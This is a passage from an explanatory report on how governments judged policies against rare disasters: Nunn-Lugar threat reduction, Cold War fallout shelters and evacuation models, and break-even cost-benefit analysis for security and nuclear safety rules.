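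The sample also missed some of the most worrying people, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes. They instead surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. An earlier survey by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2001), a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation, did reach nuclear and missile experts. It found that 21% would work in another country's military complex and 28% had taken second jobs for the money. The 21% matches the other survey's figure partly by coincidence, since working for any foreign military is a broader category than moving to one of four hostile states.

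Neither survey shows what scientists actually did. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, had emigrated, and that no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern. One former laboratory director wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 because he was desperate for work.

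Still, the survey tested a step in the chain that the scorecard left out. Officials could have produced much stronger evidence by awarding grants by lottery whenever there were too few for all qualified applicants, then following both winners and losers for several years. The outcome, whether a scientist stayed in civilian work at home, was common enough and quick enough to measure. A randomized trial looks feasible for this part of Nunn-Lugar, and it is hard to excuse not running one.

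### Would Russia have done it anyway?

Critics argued that American aid let Russia spend more on new weapons. If the United States paid to scrap an old submarine that Russia would otherwise have paid to scrap, Russia could spend the savings on a new one. Supporters pointed out that much of the money went to American contractors and equipment instead of to Moscow. That addresses worries about embezzlement, but a free service saves the recipient money just as cash does. The 1991 law also required recipients to invest substantially in dismantling weapons themselves and to forgo excessive military modernization, though such promises are hard to check.

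Critics also argue that many of the weapons would have been scrapped whatever the United States did, because missiles age and Russia agreed in 1994 to cut its forces to the limits in the START arms control treaty. Supporters reply that in the 1990s Russia could not afford to do the work quickly or safely.

Both criticisms depend on whether Russia would have paid for the work itself. If it would have, the aid freed Russian money for other uses and achieved little. If Russia would have left the submarine rusting at the dock with its reactor aboard, the aid achieved a lot and freed nothing. The answer probably changed over time. Nikitin and Woolf write that when the first agreement was signed, Russia lacked both the money and the political will to secure its weapons alone. By 2012 it could pay for much of the work, and in 2013 it took over responsibility for eliminating its missiles. Early spending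 therefore probably achieved much more per dollar than late spending, but the scorecard counts a missile destroyed in 2012 the same as one destroyed in 1995.

Some of the money was wasted. The United States spent roughly $100 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. It spent a similar amount preparing for a plant at Votkinsk to dispose of solid-fuel rocket motors, but local authorities never let it build the plant. In both cases the Pentagon had relied on Russian assurances without securing firm commitments, and it later demanded more in writing. The two failures cost perhaps 1% or 2% of the programme's total, which is a decent record for construction in a former enemy's weapons complex. They also support the use of simple counts, because it is easy to see when a plant has processed no fuel.

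The Lincoln Daily News (2011) quoted a critic of the grants to scientists who said that supporting weapons institutes probably undid whatever good the grants had done. One defender replied that Russia's military institutes posed little threat compared with those of Iran and North Korea, and that the United States and Russia were "not on the verge of war". That reply looks weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Another defender credited the centre in Moscow that distributed the grants with building a civilian research community almost from scratch. Both sides could be right, since a grant that stops a scientist from going to work for North Korea can also help keep a Russian weapons laboratory open.

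### From missiles to disease surveillance

As the work in Russia wound down, the programme shifted towards biological threats and other parts of the world. Its biological work had begun with the remains of the Soviet weapons effort. By the 2014 budget request, this work made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon's threat reduction spending and included laboratory safety and disease surveillance in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

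Some members of Congress doubted that this was a job for the Pentagon. According to the National Academy of Sciences, sceptics said that work with scientists who had never made weapons was not defence. The Pentagon answered that the ability to make biological weapons had already spread widely and that even a tiny quantity could be dangerous, so intentions now mattered more than stockpiles, and only people who knew the scientists could judge their intentions. This argument is plausible, but it makes relationships the programme's main product, and they are much harder to count than missile silos.

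The National Academy of Sciences concluded that a project could succeed at everything easy to measure "and still fail in the engagement". To keep officials from concentrating on what was easy to measure, the reviewers suggested weighting each measure by its importance and by the size of the gap it would close. In their example, consolidating and securing collections of dangerous pathogens scored 100 where the gap was large, while most safety plans and procedures scored 1. The weights are matters of judgement, but others can challenge them if they are written down.

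For its related work on export controls, the State Department used a 419-point survey that scores a country's licensing, enforcement and other safeguards. Officials use it to find weaknesses and to see whether a country has improved after receiving help. Such a score could show that a project had changed nothing, which a count of training courses would miss. In 2014, five years after the original order, a Senate bill again directed the Pentagon to measure the Nunn-Lugar programme's impact and effectiveness.

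Most of the remaining nuclear security work inside Russia ended around the start of 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea. A decade later, the wider programme came close to a much deeper cut. In WIRED's *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an unnamed Pentagon source said officials reviewing spending were considering eliminating threat reduction work, and that a cut of more than 60% would cripple it. According to internal memos, any reduction would increase the risk to the United States.

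The programme has survived so far, at least as a budget category. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) still includes a section on Cooperative Threat Reduction in its *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*. The Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation account, which pays for much more than the old Nunn-Lugar work, would stay at about $2.4 billion in 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026). Spending on nuclear weapons in the same request would rise by $3.3 billion to $27.4 billion. At hearings, some members of Congress have brought up proposed cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

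## Fallout shelters: modelling survival in a war that never happened

Nunn-Lugar was meant to keep Soviet weapons out of dangerous hands, and civil defence is meant to protect civilians if someone uses such weapons anyway. From the 1950s to the 1980s, American officials asked for money for shelters, and later for plans to evacuate cities. They expected these measures to save tens of millions of lives in a nuclear war. Engineers could test a shelter's walls, but nobody could test how many people would reach the shelters or survive the months after leaving them, so officials estimated survival with models. Depending on the assumptions, the models showed most Americans living or most of them dying.

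### What a shelter can do

A nuclear explosion kills people nearby with blast and heat. An explosion at or near ground level also throws up soil that comes down as radioactive dust, called fallout, often far from the target. *Background of Civil Defense and Current Damage Limiting Studies* (Romm, 1966) gave the example of a five-megaton bomb, which could spread fallout over an area 560 km long and 120 km wide. Romm helped run the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense and was arguing for its programme.

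The protection factor measures how much a shelter reduces radiation:

dose inside = dose outside ÷ protection factor

A dose of 2,000 rem would kill anyone in the open. Someone in a shelter with a protection factor of 40 would receive 50 rem instead, which would probably not make them ill at the time but would slightly raise their risk of cancer. A dose of about 450 rem kills roughly half the people who receive it. For people in the shelter to receive that much, the dose outside would have to reach about 18,000 rem.

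Any heavy material can shield people from fallout radiation. OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that 46 cm of earth or 30 cm of concrete cuts the radiation to a tenth. A second layer of the same thickness cuts it to a hundredth, so reducing it by a factor of 40 takes about 73 cm of earth or 49 cm of concrete. Waiting also helps, because fallout loses about 90% of its intensity with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two weeks it is about a thousandth as intense as it was after one hour.

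Even short trips outside greatly increase the dose. Suppose someone in that shelter spends one hour in every 24 outside and receives a twenty-fourth of the outdoor dose without protection. Their total dose is 2,000 × (1/24 + 23/24 ÷ 40), or about 131 rem, and the effective protection factor drops from 40 to about 15.

Experiments supported the physics. In 1953 the government exploded a bomb near two furnished wooden houses in Nevada. The nearer house collapsed from about a kilometre away, but simple shelters in its basement protected the mannequins inside them. In another test, engineers pumped a radioactive cobalt source through a long tube to simulate contaminated ground, and measured a protection factor of about 5,000 at the centre of a shelter. A Navy laboratory exposed steel structures to real fallout and found that the official formulas predicted their protection fairly well. Field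 tests in the 1970s found that families with tools and instructions could build adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours.

These were component tests, like crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid. They left little doubt that a good shelter would protect people from fallout if they reached it in time, stayed inside and had enough air, water and food.

### From shelter walls to lives saved

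To turn this into an estimate for a whole country, planners had to choose an attack. They set the number and size of the bombs, the targets, the height of the explosions and the winds, then worked out who would survive the blast and how much fallout would reach them. In simplified form, the rest of the calculation is

lives saved = N × f × u × s

Here N is the population, f is the share who would survive the blast but die of fallout without shelter, u is the share of those people who would use a good shelter properly, and s is the share of shelter users who would survive what came afterwards. With 210 million people, f at 30%, u at 80% and s at 100%, shelters save about 50 million lives. If u is instead 50% and s is 70%, they save 22 million. The tests showed only that a shelter would work for someone who used it properly, and provided little evidence about f, u or s.

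The Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither report after the panel's chairman, contained an early plan for national shelters. The panel recommended fallout shelters across the country but only research on blast shelters. Its proposed defences, including the shelters, would have cost at least $25 billion between 1958 and 1963, according to War Room, a US Army War College journal. President Eisenhower decided against a large federal building programme and encouraged households to build their own shelters.

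President Kennedy tried again in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and described civil defence as a kind of insurance. He proposed to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings, subsidise it in new ones and build separate shelters where neither would be enough. Since the plan relied mostly on existing buildings, officials had to set a minimum level of protection, and they chose a protection factor of 40. Romm reported that in one simulated attack, 96.5% of those who survived the blast would also survive the fallout with a factor of 40. The figure was 98.5% with a factor of 100 and about 45% with only the protection of ordinary buildings and terrain. By January 1966 surveyors had found 142 million spaces with a factor of at least 40. Requiring a factor of 100 would have ruled out about 55 million of them.

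The Pentagon also compared shelters with other defences in "damage-limiting" studies. One simulated an attack of more than 5,000 megatons on the United States of 1970, aimed mainly at killing as many people as possible. In the simulation, 144 million of 210 million Americans died without shelters.

| Defence | Cost | Additional lives saved | Cost per life saved if the attack happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
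| Fallout shelters for everyone | $3.5 billion | almost 50 million | about $70 |
| Blast shelters in the 100 largest cities | about $25 billion | 25 million | about $1,000 |
| Missile defence of 22 cities | $14–18 billion | 28 million | about $500–640 |

The missile defence figures are based on a system that never fails. All three defences together would save about 100 million people and cost more than $40 billion, but about 45 million people would still die.

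Fallout shelters look very cost-effective on these figures. Even if there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a war while the shelters lasted, they would cost about $70,000 per expected life saved, or roughly $700,000 in today's money. The case for them therefore depended much more on whether they would really save anything like 50 million people, and whether building them would affect the chance of war, than on how likely war was.

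Romm called the estimate pessimistic, and in some ways it was. The Pentagon assumed that 10% of people would not use the shelters at all, and that others would arrive late, leave early or go out too often. But nobody had observed how people behave after a nuclear attack, so these allowances were guesses too.

### Evacuating the cities

Fallout shelters offer little protection to people close to an explosion, and by the 1970s the Soviet Union had enough warheads to hit hundreds of American cities and bases. Planners turned to "crisis relocation", moving city residents to small towns and farms before an attack. President Carter made it part of civil defence policy in September 1978, according to *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history commissioned by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

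One of the studies behind the policy was Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge (1978), in *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs*. The Pentagon's civil defence agency had asked for programmes that would let at least half to two thirds of Americans survive a large attack. Sullivan and colleagues calculated the share of survivors for five arrangements:

| What city residents do | Evacuees not targeted | Evacuees targeted |
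|---|---:|---:|
| Stay, with no civil defence | 20% | – |
| Stay and use existing shelter | 38% | – |
| Go to farms and hamlets with some fallout protection | 87% | 71% |
| Move less far, to places with blast shelters | 91% | 80% |
| Stay and use strong blast shelters everywhere | 90% | – |

Evacuating people to farms and hamlets would cost about three times existing civil defence spending, much less than building strong blast shelters for everyone. In 1982, FEMA made evacuation the centre of a seven-year, $4.2 billion plan. According to GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), FEMA believed up to 80% of Americans could initially survive if the cities were evacuated, compared with about 40% under existing arrangements.

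OTA's report gave a much gloomier impression, though it did not reject civil defence. OTA accepted that effective shelter and evacuation could save many lives, but doubted that a government programme would necessarily deliver either. It concluded that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those in the models. OTA did not try to decide what size of programme would be worth the money, and GAO did not evaluate FEMA's assumptions, so Congress had no assessment of the 80% figure from either agency.

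### Where the estimates parted

FEMA assumed that people would have three to seven days to leave, reasoning that the Soviet Union would evacuate its own cities before attacking, which would be visible and take at least a week. This is plausible for a war planned in advance, but not for one that begins with an accident or a crisis that escalates overnight. A president might also hesitate to order an evacuation that could alarm the other side. If a complete evacuation had only a 50% chance of happening, and survival was otherwise 40%, average survival would be 60% rather than 80%. OTA warned that an attack during the evacuation might kill more people than if everyone had stayed at home, so the true average could be lower still.

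The plan also needed people to cooperate. Sullivan and colleagues assumed that 80% of people in target areas would leave, 6% would stay to run essential services, and 14% would refuse or be unable to go. They relied partly on evacuations before natural disasters, which are reasonable evidence that people will leave when officials tell them to. But hurricane evacuations usually cover a limited area, and neighbouring areas can help. The Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the plan, noted that the plan would move 150 million people out of 400 areas.

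Planners could have tested part of this by evacuating a few towns, feeding the evacuees and counting how many found adequate shelter. Sullivan and colleagues thought public drills were unnecessary and possibly harmful, since people would cooperate less if they knew it was a drill. That is a fair objection to measuring willingness to leave this way, but a drill could still have revealed blocked roads and missing supplies. GAO later asked Congress to consider having FEMA complete the whole programme in a few representative areas, to see whether it worked.

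Estimates also differed because of assumptions about how well evacuees would be protected from fallout in the countryside. OTA compared a 1977 Pentagon study, which put deaths after evacuation at 40 to 55 million, with a civil defence agency study that put them at 20 million. Most of the gap came from different assumptions about whether evacuees could find or dig good shelter, perhaps in frozen ground.

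These estimates covered only deaths in the first 30 days. OTA described the following months as a race to restore production before supplies ran out, and could not predict whether the survivors would succeed. *Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack*, by Haaland, Chester and Wigner, tried to model whether evacuees could survive this stage after an attack of 6,559 megatons. In 1983, other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists still dispute how severe this effect would be, but the civil defence models of the 1970s left it out.

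Doctors objected that hospitals, drugs and medical staff were concentrated in the cities that bombs would destroy. They expected infections to spread among hungry people in crowded shelters, many of them weakened by radiation. Sullivan and colleagues had left such deaths out of their totals because earlier studies suggested there would be relatively few with proper planning. But the doctors were right that this planning hardly existed. *The Lie of “Crisis Relocation”*, an opinion article in *Dissent*, said virtually the whole scientific and medical community had dismissed evacuation. This overstated the agreement, since Wigner, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, was a prominent supporter of civil defence.

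Some of the strongest criticism came from people who were supposed to carry out the plans. Marilyn Braun, a civil defence official in Greensboro, North Carolina, told a House subcommittee in April 1982 that she and her assistant had spent three and a half years studying the material. After a year they began to doubt that what the government had sent them was objective. Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982) reported that she had concluded the local programme could not protect the public. FEMA counted only 39 local governments that had rejected evacuation planning by June 1982, but GAO found that most of the others had done little to make their plans usable.

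### Could protection make war more likely?

Shelters might also change the chance or size of an attack, a more basic problem that even a perfect model of survival would have left out. Leaders who expected most of their people to survive might take more risks in a crisis. An enemy might respond to shelters by adding weapons, or see an evacuation as preparation for a first strike and attack before it was complete.

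Supporters replied that shelters would make war less likely. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records that in January 1958 Leo Hoegh, Eisenhower's civil defence chief, argued that the Gaither shelters would convince an enemy that the United States could survive an attack and would be ready to retaliate. Others at the meeting wanted to spend the money on weapons that might deter an attack, since shelters could not stop one. Harold Stassen, another of Eisenhower's advisers, answered that deterrence might fail, and survival would then depend on protection from radiation.

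The Pentagon estimated that an attack that would kill 144 million people without shelters would kill about 94 million with them. On these figures, shelters would increase expected American deaths only if they raised the probability of that war by more than about 53%, for example from 1% to more than 1.53%. Basements stocked with water and biscuits seem unlikely to raise the risk that much, since tens of millions of people would still die. An increase that large is easier to imagine from an evacuation during a crisis.

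An enemy could also reduce the benefit by changing its targets. Sullivan and colleagues calculated that targeting evacuees would cut survival from 87% to 71%. Larger attacks would also reduce the total number of survivors, even if, as Romm argued, they would not make fallout shelters obsolete because a growing share of survivors would owe their lives to the shelters. By the late 1960s Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had backed the shelters, was arguing that the Soviet Union could cancel out large American defences by adding missiles.

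Cold War history offers only weak evidence either way on whether civil defence made war more likely. The Soviet Union had a much larger programme than the United States, with more than 100,000 full-time staff, and American worries about it helped revive interest in evacuation in the 1970s. So one side's protection did provoke a response, but that does not show that it increased the risk of war. Testing shelters could not answer the question, because the uncertainty was about what governments would do.

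### What Congress paid for

Congress authorised only the first part of Kennedy's plan, the search for existing shelter space. It approved his extra $207 million for 1962 in full, but later refused to subsidise shelters in new buildings. Officials had marked about 118,000 buildings as shelters by 1971. Most of the space was in the wrong place for fallout protection, with 2.5 spaces per person in major cities and fewer than 0.4 elsewhere. The food and medical supplies bought in the early 1960s expired, and nobody replaced them.

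FEMA's evacuation plan did no better. FEMA requested $252 million for 1983, about a quarter of the Kennedy administration's inflation-adjusted spending after the Berlin crisis, according to Time's *Dig a Hole*. Congress gave it $148 million, and the next year $169 million of the $254 million it sought. There was no money for marking or stocking shelters in 1983. By the end of that year, FEMA had finished 1,489 of 3,135 basic evacuation plans, mostly for less populated areas, and none of the fuller plans for sustaining people after they arrived. GAO visited 11 radio stations that were supposed to keep broadcasting after an attack and found deficiencies in all of them.

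Congress was paying for only part of the programme, which undermined the survival estimate that had justified it. Sullivan and colleagues cited preliminary findings that evacuation might be only half as effective without supporting systems such as shelters, water and emergency communications. If that halved the gain FEMA expected, survival would rise from 40% to 60%, not 80%.

Yoshpe concluded that three decades of work had produced only a "marginal" programme, and blamed neglect by presidents and Congress. They may have neglected it partly because they reasonably judged the survival estimates too uncertain. But the uncertainty was a better argument against relying on mass evacuation than against cheap fallout protection, which would have saved some lives under a wide range of assumptions. FEMA gave up crisis relocation in the mid-1980s, and Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act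 in 1994.

### Switzerland, Finland and Europe's new shelters

Switzerland and Finland spread the cost of shelters over decades by having developers include them in new buildings. Swiss law has required shelter space in new housing since the 1960s, and the country now has about nine million places, more than one for each resident. Finland has about 50,000 shelters with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. American planners considered the same approach, but OTA noted that it could take 20 years to give cities adequate protection.

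People can reach a shelter under their own building in minutes, so these programmes need much less warning than an evacuation. They still depend on supplies, maintenance and recovery after an attack, and no nuclear war has tested them. Their record is also weak evidence of whether shelters would have made the superpowers more aggressive, because neither country has nuclear weapons.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded other European governments to start building again. A Polish law that took effect in January 2025 commits at least 0.3% of national income a year to civil protection and requires shelter space in many new buildings. The same month, Norway's government proposed restoring a requirement, dropped in 1998, for shelters in large new buildings. Estonia passed a similar requirement that applies from July 2026. Germany had only 579 public shelters left, with room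 for less than 1% of its population. In June 2025 the head of its civil protection office, Ralph Tiesler, called for a million places in adapted tunnels, underground stations and car parks.

Officials justify these plans partly by citing military and intelligence judgements about the threat, including warnings that Russia could be able to attack a NATO country by 2029. These are expert opinions about another government's intentions and strength, and outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. As evidence that shelters protect people, officials point to Ukraine, where people have used basements and metro stations during missile and drone attacks. This is much better evidence than the American planners had, because the attacks are real and frequent. But it mainly concerns conventional weapons, so it supports shelters against blast and flying debris more than against fallout.

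The war in Ukraine has also shown that many listed shelters can be unusable. On 1 June 2023 three people died outside a clinic in Kyiv after they found its shelter closed during a missile attack. The government then inspected about 63,000 shelters across the country and found that roughly a quarter were locked or unfit for use.

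## Safety and security rules: asking how likely a disaster must be to justify the cost

Congress could stop a shelter programme by refusing to fund it, but with regulation the government orders companies, travellers or drivers to bear the cost of protection. *Guidance Is Not Enough* notes that US agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules for over 40 years. When a rule guards against a rare disaster, the agency can usually estimate what the rule will cost but not how likely the disaster is. Agencies therefore often calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

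### Circular A-4

Under a 1993 executive order, an agency may adopt a significant rule only after "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, unless Congress has set a different test by law. The order states that some benefits are hard to quantify. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4. When it issued the 2003 version, OMB warned that it could return a rule whose analysis was inadequate.

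Avoided deaths are often the main benefit of a safety rule, and agencies price them with the value of a statistical life. For example, if people will each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death (Sunstein, 2014, *The Limits of Quantification*). By 2022 agencies typically used values of $10 million to $12 million, according to the 2023 revision of OMB's *Circular No. A-4*.

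In both versions, OMB asks agencies that cannot quantify an important benefit to describe it, explain why they could not quantify it and list it prominently. The 2003 version said they should also consider a break-even analysis. In 2023 OMB softened "should" to "may", but added advice on catastrophes. Under that advice, an agency that can estimate the damage from a disaster, but not how much a rule would change its probability, can calculate how large the change would need to be to justify the rule's cost, provided it does not imply that it knows whether the rule will achieve that change.

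The two versions differ more on discounting, which converts future costs and benefits into present values. In 2003 OMB asked for results at both 3% a year, roughly the return on government bonds, and 7%, roughly the return on private investment. In 2023 it replaced both with 2% for the first 30 years, based on more recent bond returns, and a declining rate after that. Preventing $1 billion of damage 50 years from now is worth about $34 million today at 7%, $228 million at 3% and $372 million at 2%.

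The 2023 version also encouraged agencies to allow for risk aversion, since people will pay more than the average loss to avoid a ruinous one. Under the default setting of OMB's formula, a 1% chance of losing half of one's income counts as about 1.6 times the average loss, and a 1% chance of losing 90% counts as about four times the average loss.

President Trump revoked the Biden order that had prompted the revision, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* describes, and in January 2025 he told OMB to bring back the 2003 text. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by OMB's director, Vought (2025), restored the 1992 version of the separate guidance on government spending programmes, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. That rate counts against projects such as asteroid surveys, which cost money now and may prevent damage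 only decades later. The choice of rate matters much less for a rule whose costs and benefits both recur every year.

### Deriving the break-even point

Suppose that without a rule, attacks would happen λ times a year and each would cause damage worth L. The expected annual loss is λL. A rule that cuts the chance of an attack by a share r saves rλL a year on average. If it costs C a year, it pays when

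rλL > C, or λ > C ÷ (rL)

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent 10% of attacks that each cost $10 billion. The break-even rate is $100 million ÷ (0.10 × $10 billion) = 0.1 attacks a year, so the rule is worth its cost if attacks would otherwise happen more than once every ten years. If it would prevent only 1% of attacks, the break-even rate rises to one attack a year. Even if it would prevent every attack, the break-even rate is one a century.

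An agency that has an estimate of the expected annual loss can rearrange the formula to find the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the rule:

r > C ÷ (λL)

### A border rule and an insurer's model of terrorism

In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) of the RAND Corporation applied the rearranged formula to a proposal that US citizens show a passport or similar card when returning by land from Canada or Mexico. A consulting firm had already estimated the cost of the documents, the value of trips people would no longer take and the government's spending on checks. For the version the border agency preferred, these totaled about $360 million a year at a 3% discount rate and $380 million at 7%.

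The researchers estimated the loss from terrorism with a model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a sponsor of their research centre, had built for insurers. It covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets, and multiplies the probability of each attack by the damage it would do. The damage estimates come from physical models of blasts and other hazards, and the probabilities come from experts who meet twice a year to judge what terrorists want to do and can do. In the model, all the attacks together cause an average of 450 deaths and $1.3 billion in property damage and lost business a year.

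Valuing each death at $3 million or $6 million, LaTourrette and Willis put the total loss at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would therefore have to cut terrorism risk by 7% to 13% to repay its cost. They also tried halving and doubling the risk, and counting only medical costs and lost work for each casualty, which they considered far too low:

| How the study valued casualties | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Double the standard risk |
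|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| $3 million per death, low values for injuries | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| $6 million per death, high values for injuries | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The required reduction varies tenfold across the table, and a factor of two either way may understate the uncertainty about attacks. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, counted 19 people killed by Islamist terrorists in the United States in the 12 years after 11 September 2001. The RMS estimate assumed that kind of threat but averaged 450 deaths a year. The model could still be right, because if most of those deaths came from attacks that killed 10,000 people about once every 22 years, there would be a 58% chance of no such attack in 12 years. But the shortage of such attacks means that the experts' probabilities had very little behind them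 that anyone could check.

The study left out several kinds of loss, including damage to government buildings, harm to people who were not at work and wider economic disruption. Counting them would make the rule easier to justify. The study also left out any trade lost at the border, and counting that would make the rule harder to justify.

LaTourrette and Willis also worked through a single scenario, a nuclear explosion, using a slightly higher cost of $425 million a year. At the model's average loss of $42 billion, the rule would justify its cost if it prevented one explosion every 100 years. At the highest loss of $625 billion, preventing one about every 1,400 years would be enough. These requirements are harder to meet than they sound, because a rule can prevent one explosion a century only if at least one a century would otherwise happen. The researchers preferred to model all attacks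 together because terrorists who find one plan blocked may switch to another.

They did not estimate whether the border rule would reduce risk by 7% or 13%. Either reduction seems a lot to expect, since it would have to apply to all terrorism in the country, including plots by people already living there. The rule took effect in June 2009.

### What the threshold can be compared with

Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, argues that agencies should use break-even analysis whenever they cannot quantify benefits. He thinks this forces them to set out what they know and what they would have to believe. Sometimes they can show that even the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, or compare the benefit with something they have already priced, such as a statistical life. If they can do neither, Sunstein wants them to identify the missing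 information and state the conditions under which the rule would be justified.

One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. For the rule to break even, its other benefits had to be worth roughly $150 million to $355 million. The department pointed out that many of the victims were small children, that some of the drivers were the children's own parents, and that cameras make parking easier. People can disagree about how much those things are worth, but the accidents happen regularly.

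For a rare disaster, the missing number is the probability. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) points out that agencies use break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to make a single estimate, so their upper and lower limits may be unreliable too. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat a small risk as no risk. Farber's examples of disasters that agencies failed to anticipate include the use of airliners as weapons and the tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns.

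Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and would eliminate a hazard that probably causes losses of $50 million a year but has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion a year. The rule is worth having because the average loss is $245 million a year, but an agency that considered only the most likely loss would reject it.

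Farber concludes that the case for break-even analysis is unproven and suggests that formal decision theory or a plain description of the risks may sometimes work better. His objection is strongest when the break-even rate falls within the range that informed people consider plausible. An agency does not need a precise probability to reject a rule whose benefits would exceed its costs only if there were several attacks a day.

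### Homeland security spending after 2001

Mueller and Stewart (2011) found roughly this in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, which applied the method to a whole area of policy. They estimated that by 2009 American governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 2001. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public removed 50% of the risk of terrorism, and that the extra spending removed another 45%. They thought these assumptions favored the extra spending, because governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first.

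| Damage from one attack | Example | Attacks needed for the spending to pay |
|---:|---|---:|
| $100 million | A small successful bombing | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb at a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central, New York | 1 in 30 years |

These are the attacks that would succeed without any protection, and the new spending would have to stop 45% of them. For the smallest attacks, that is 750 a year. Mueller and Stewart wrote in their summary that the spending would have to stop all 1,667, which is more than their formula requires, but 750 is still about two a day.

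Mueller and Stewart thought some security spending could be justified. In the 2014 article, they judged that reinforced cockpit doors appear to be worth their cost. They also calculated that the FBI's $3 billion a year for counterterrorism would be worth spending if, once every 60 years, it reduced the damage from an attack like that of 2001 by 90%.

The RAND study gives a less one-sided result. Mueller and Stewart tested one size of attack at a time, while the RMS model adds all sizes together. Its estimate of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year is the loss that remained with security in place. If that loss is the 5% of risk that Mueller and Stewart assumed was left, the original risk was $54 billion to $104 billion a year, and the 45% they credit to the new spending is worth $24 billion to $47 billion. The spending would then cost two or three times what it saves. If the true risk was double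 the RMS estimate, the savings would exceed the cost at the top of that range but not at the bottom. Anyone who finds the model's 450 deaths a year too high will side with Mueller and Stewart.

The possibility of a nuclear attack does not justify the spending either, they argue, because someone who fears one should fund measures aimed at nuclear terrorism. Nunn-Lugar and related work in Russia, for example, cost about $1 billion a year in 2002. If that work made a $1 trillion explosion a tenth less likely, its benefits would exceed its cost provided that such an explosion would otherwise happen more than once in 100 years.

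Some security measures also cause deaths. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays and charges led people to drive instead of fly, causing 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

A study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing lives lost to terrorism at twice the usual figure. Even doubling the entire cost of each attack would leave the break-even rate for small attacks above 800 a year. The department's attitude to this kind of test is clearer from its response when GAO asked for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. It agreed that a study would "better inform Congress" but said that doing one "would place significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart thought a few skilled analysts could finish it within a year.

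The department also often added probabilities to consequences instead of multiplying them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it often gave a potential target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the harm an attack would do, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 and outrank a target that scored 70, with 50 points for vulnerability and harm and the full 20 for likelihood.

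In 2010 a National Research Council committee advised placing only low confidence in most of the department's risk analyses. It made an exception for natural disasters, where the department had extensive data and had checked its methods against real events.

### Nuclear plants: building a probability from parts

Nuclear regulators face a rare disaster too, but they can estimate its probability from failures that are common enough to count. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with an event that could lead to an accident and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, its emergency generators all fail in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, and operators then fail to restore cooling in time in 1 case out of 10. The chance that this sequence damages the reactor core is

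1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000 a year

Analysts repeat this for many sequences and add the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first study of this kind for full-sized power reactors in 1975. It now uses a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor as a benchmark. The assessments also show which improvements would reduce the total most. For example, they showed that a complete loss of power could account for a large part of the risk, and in 1988 the commission required every plant to be able to withstand one for a set period.

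The commission must require whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection, regardless of the expense. Beyond that legal minimum, it can generally order changes to an existing plant only if they would substantially improve safety and the benefit justifies the cost.

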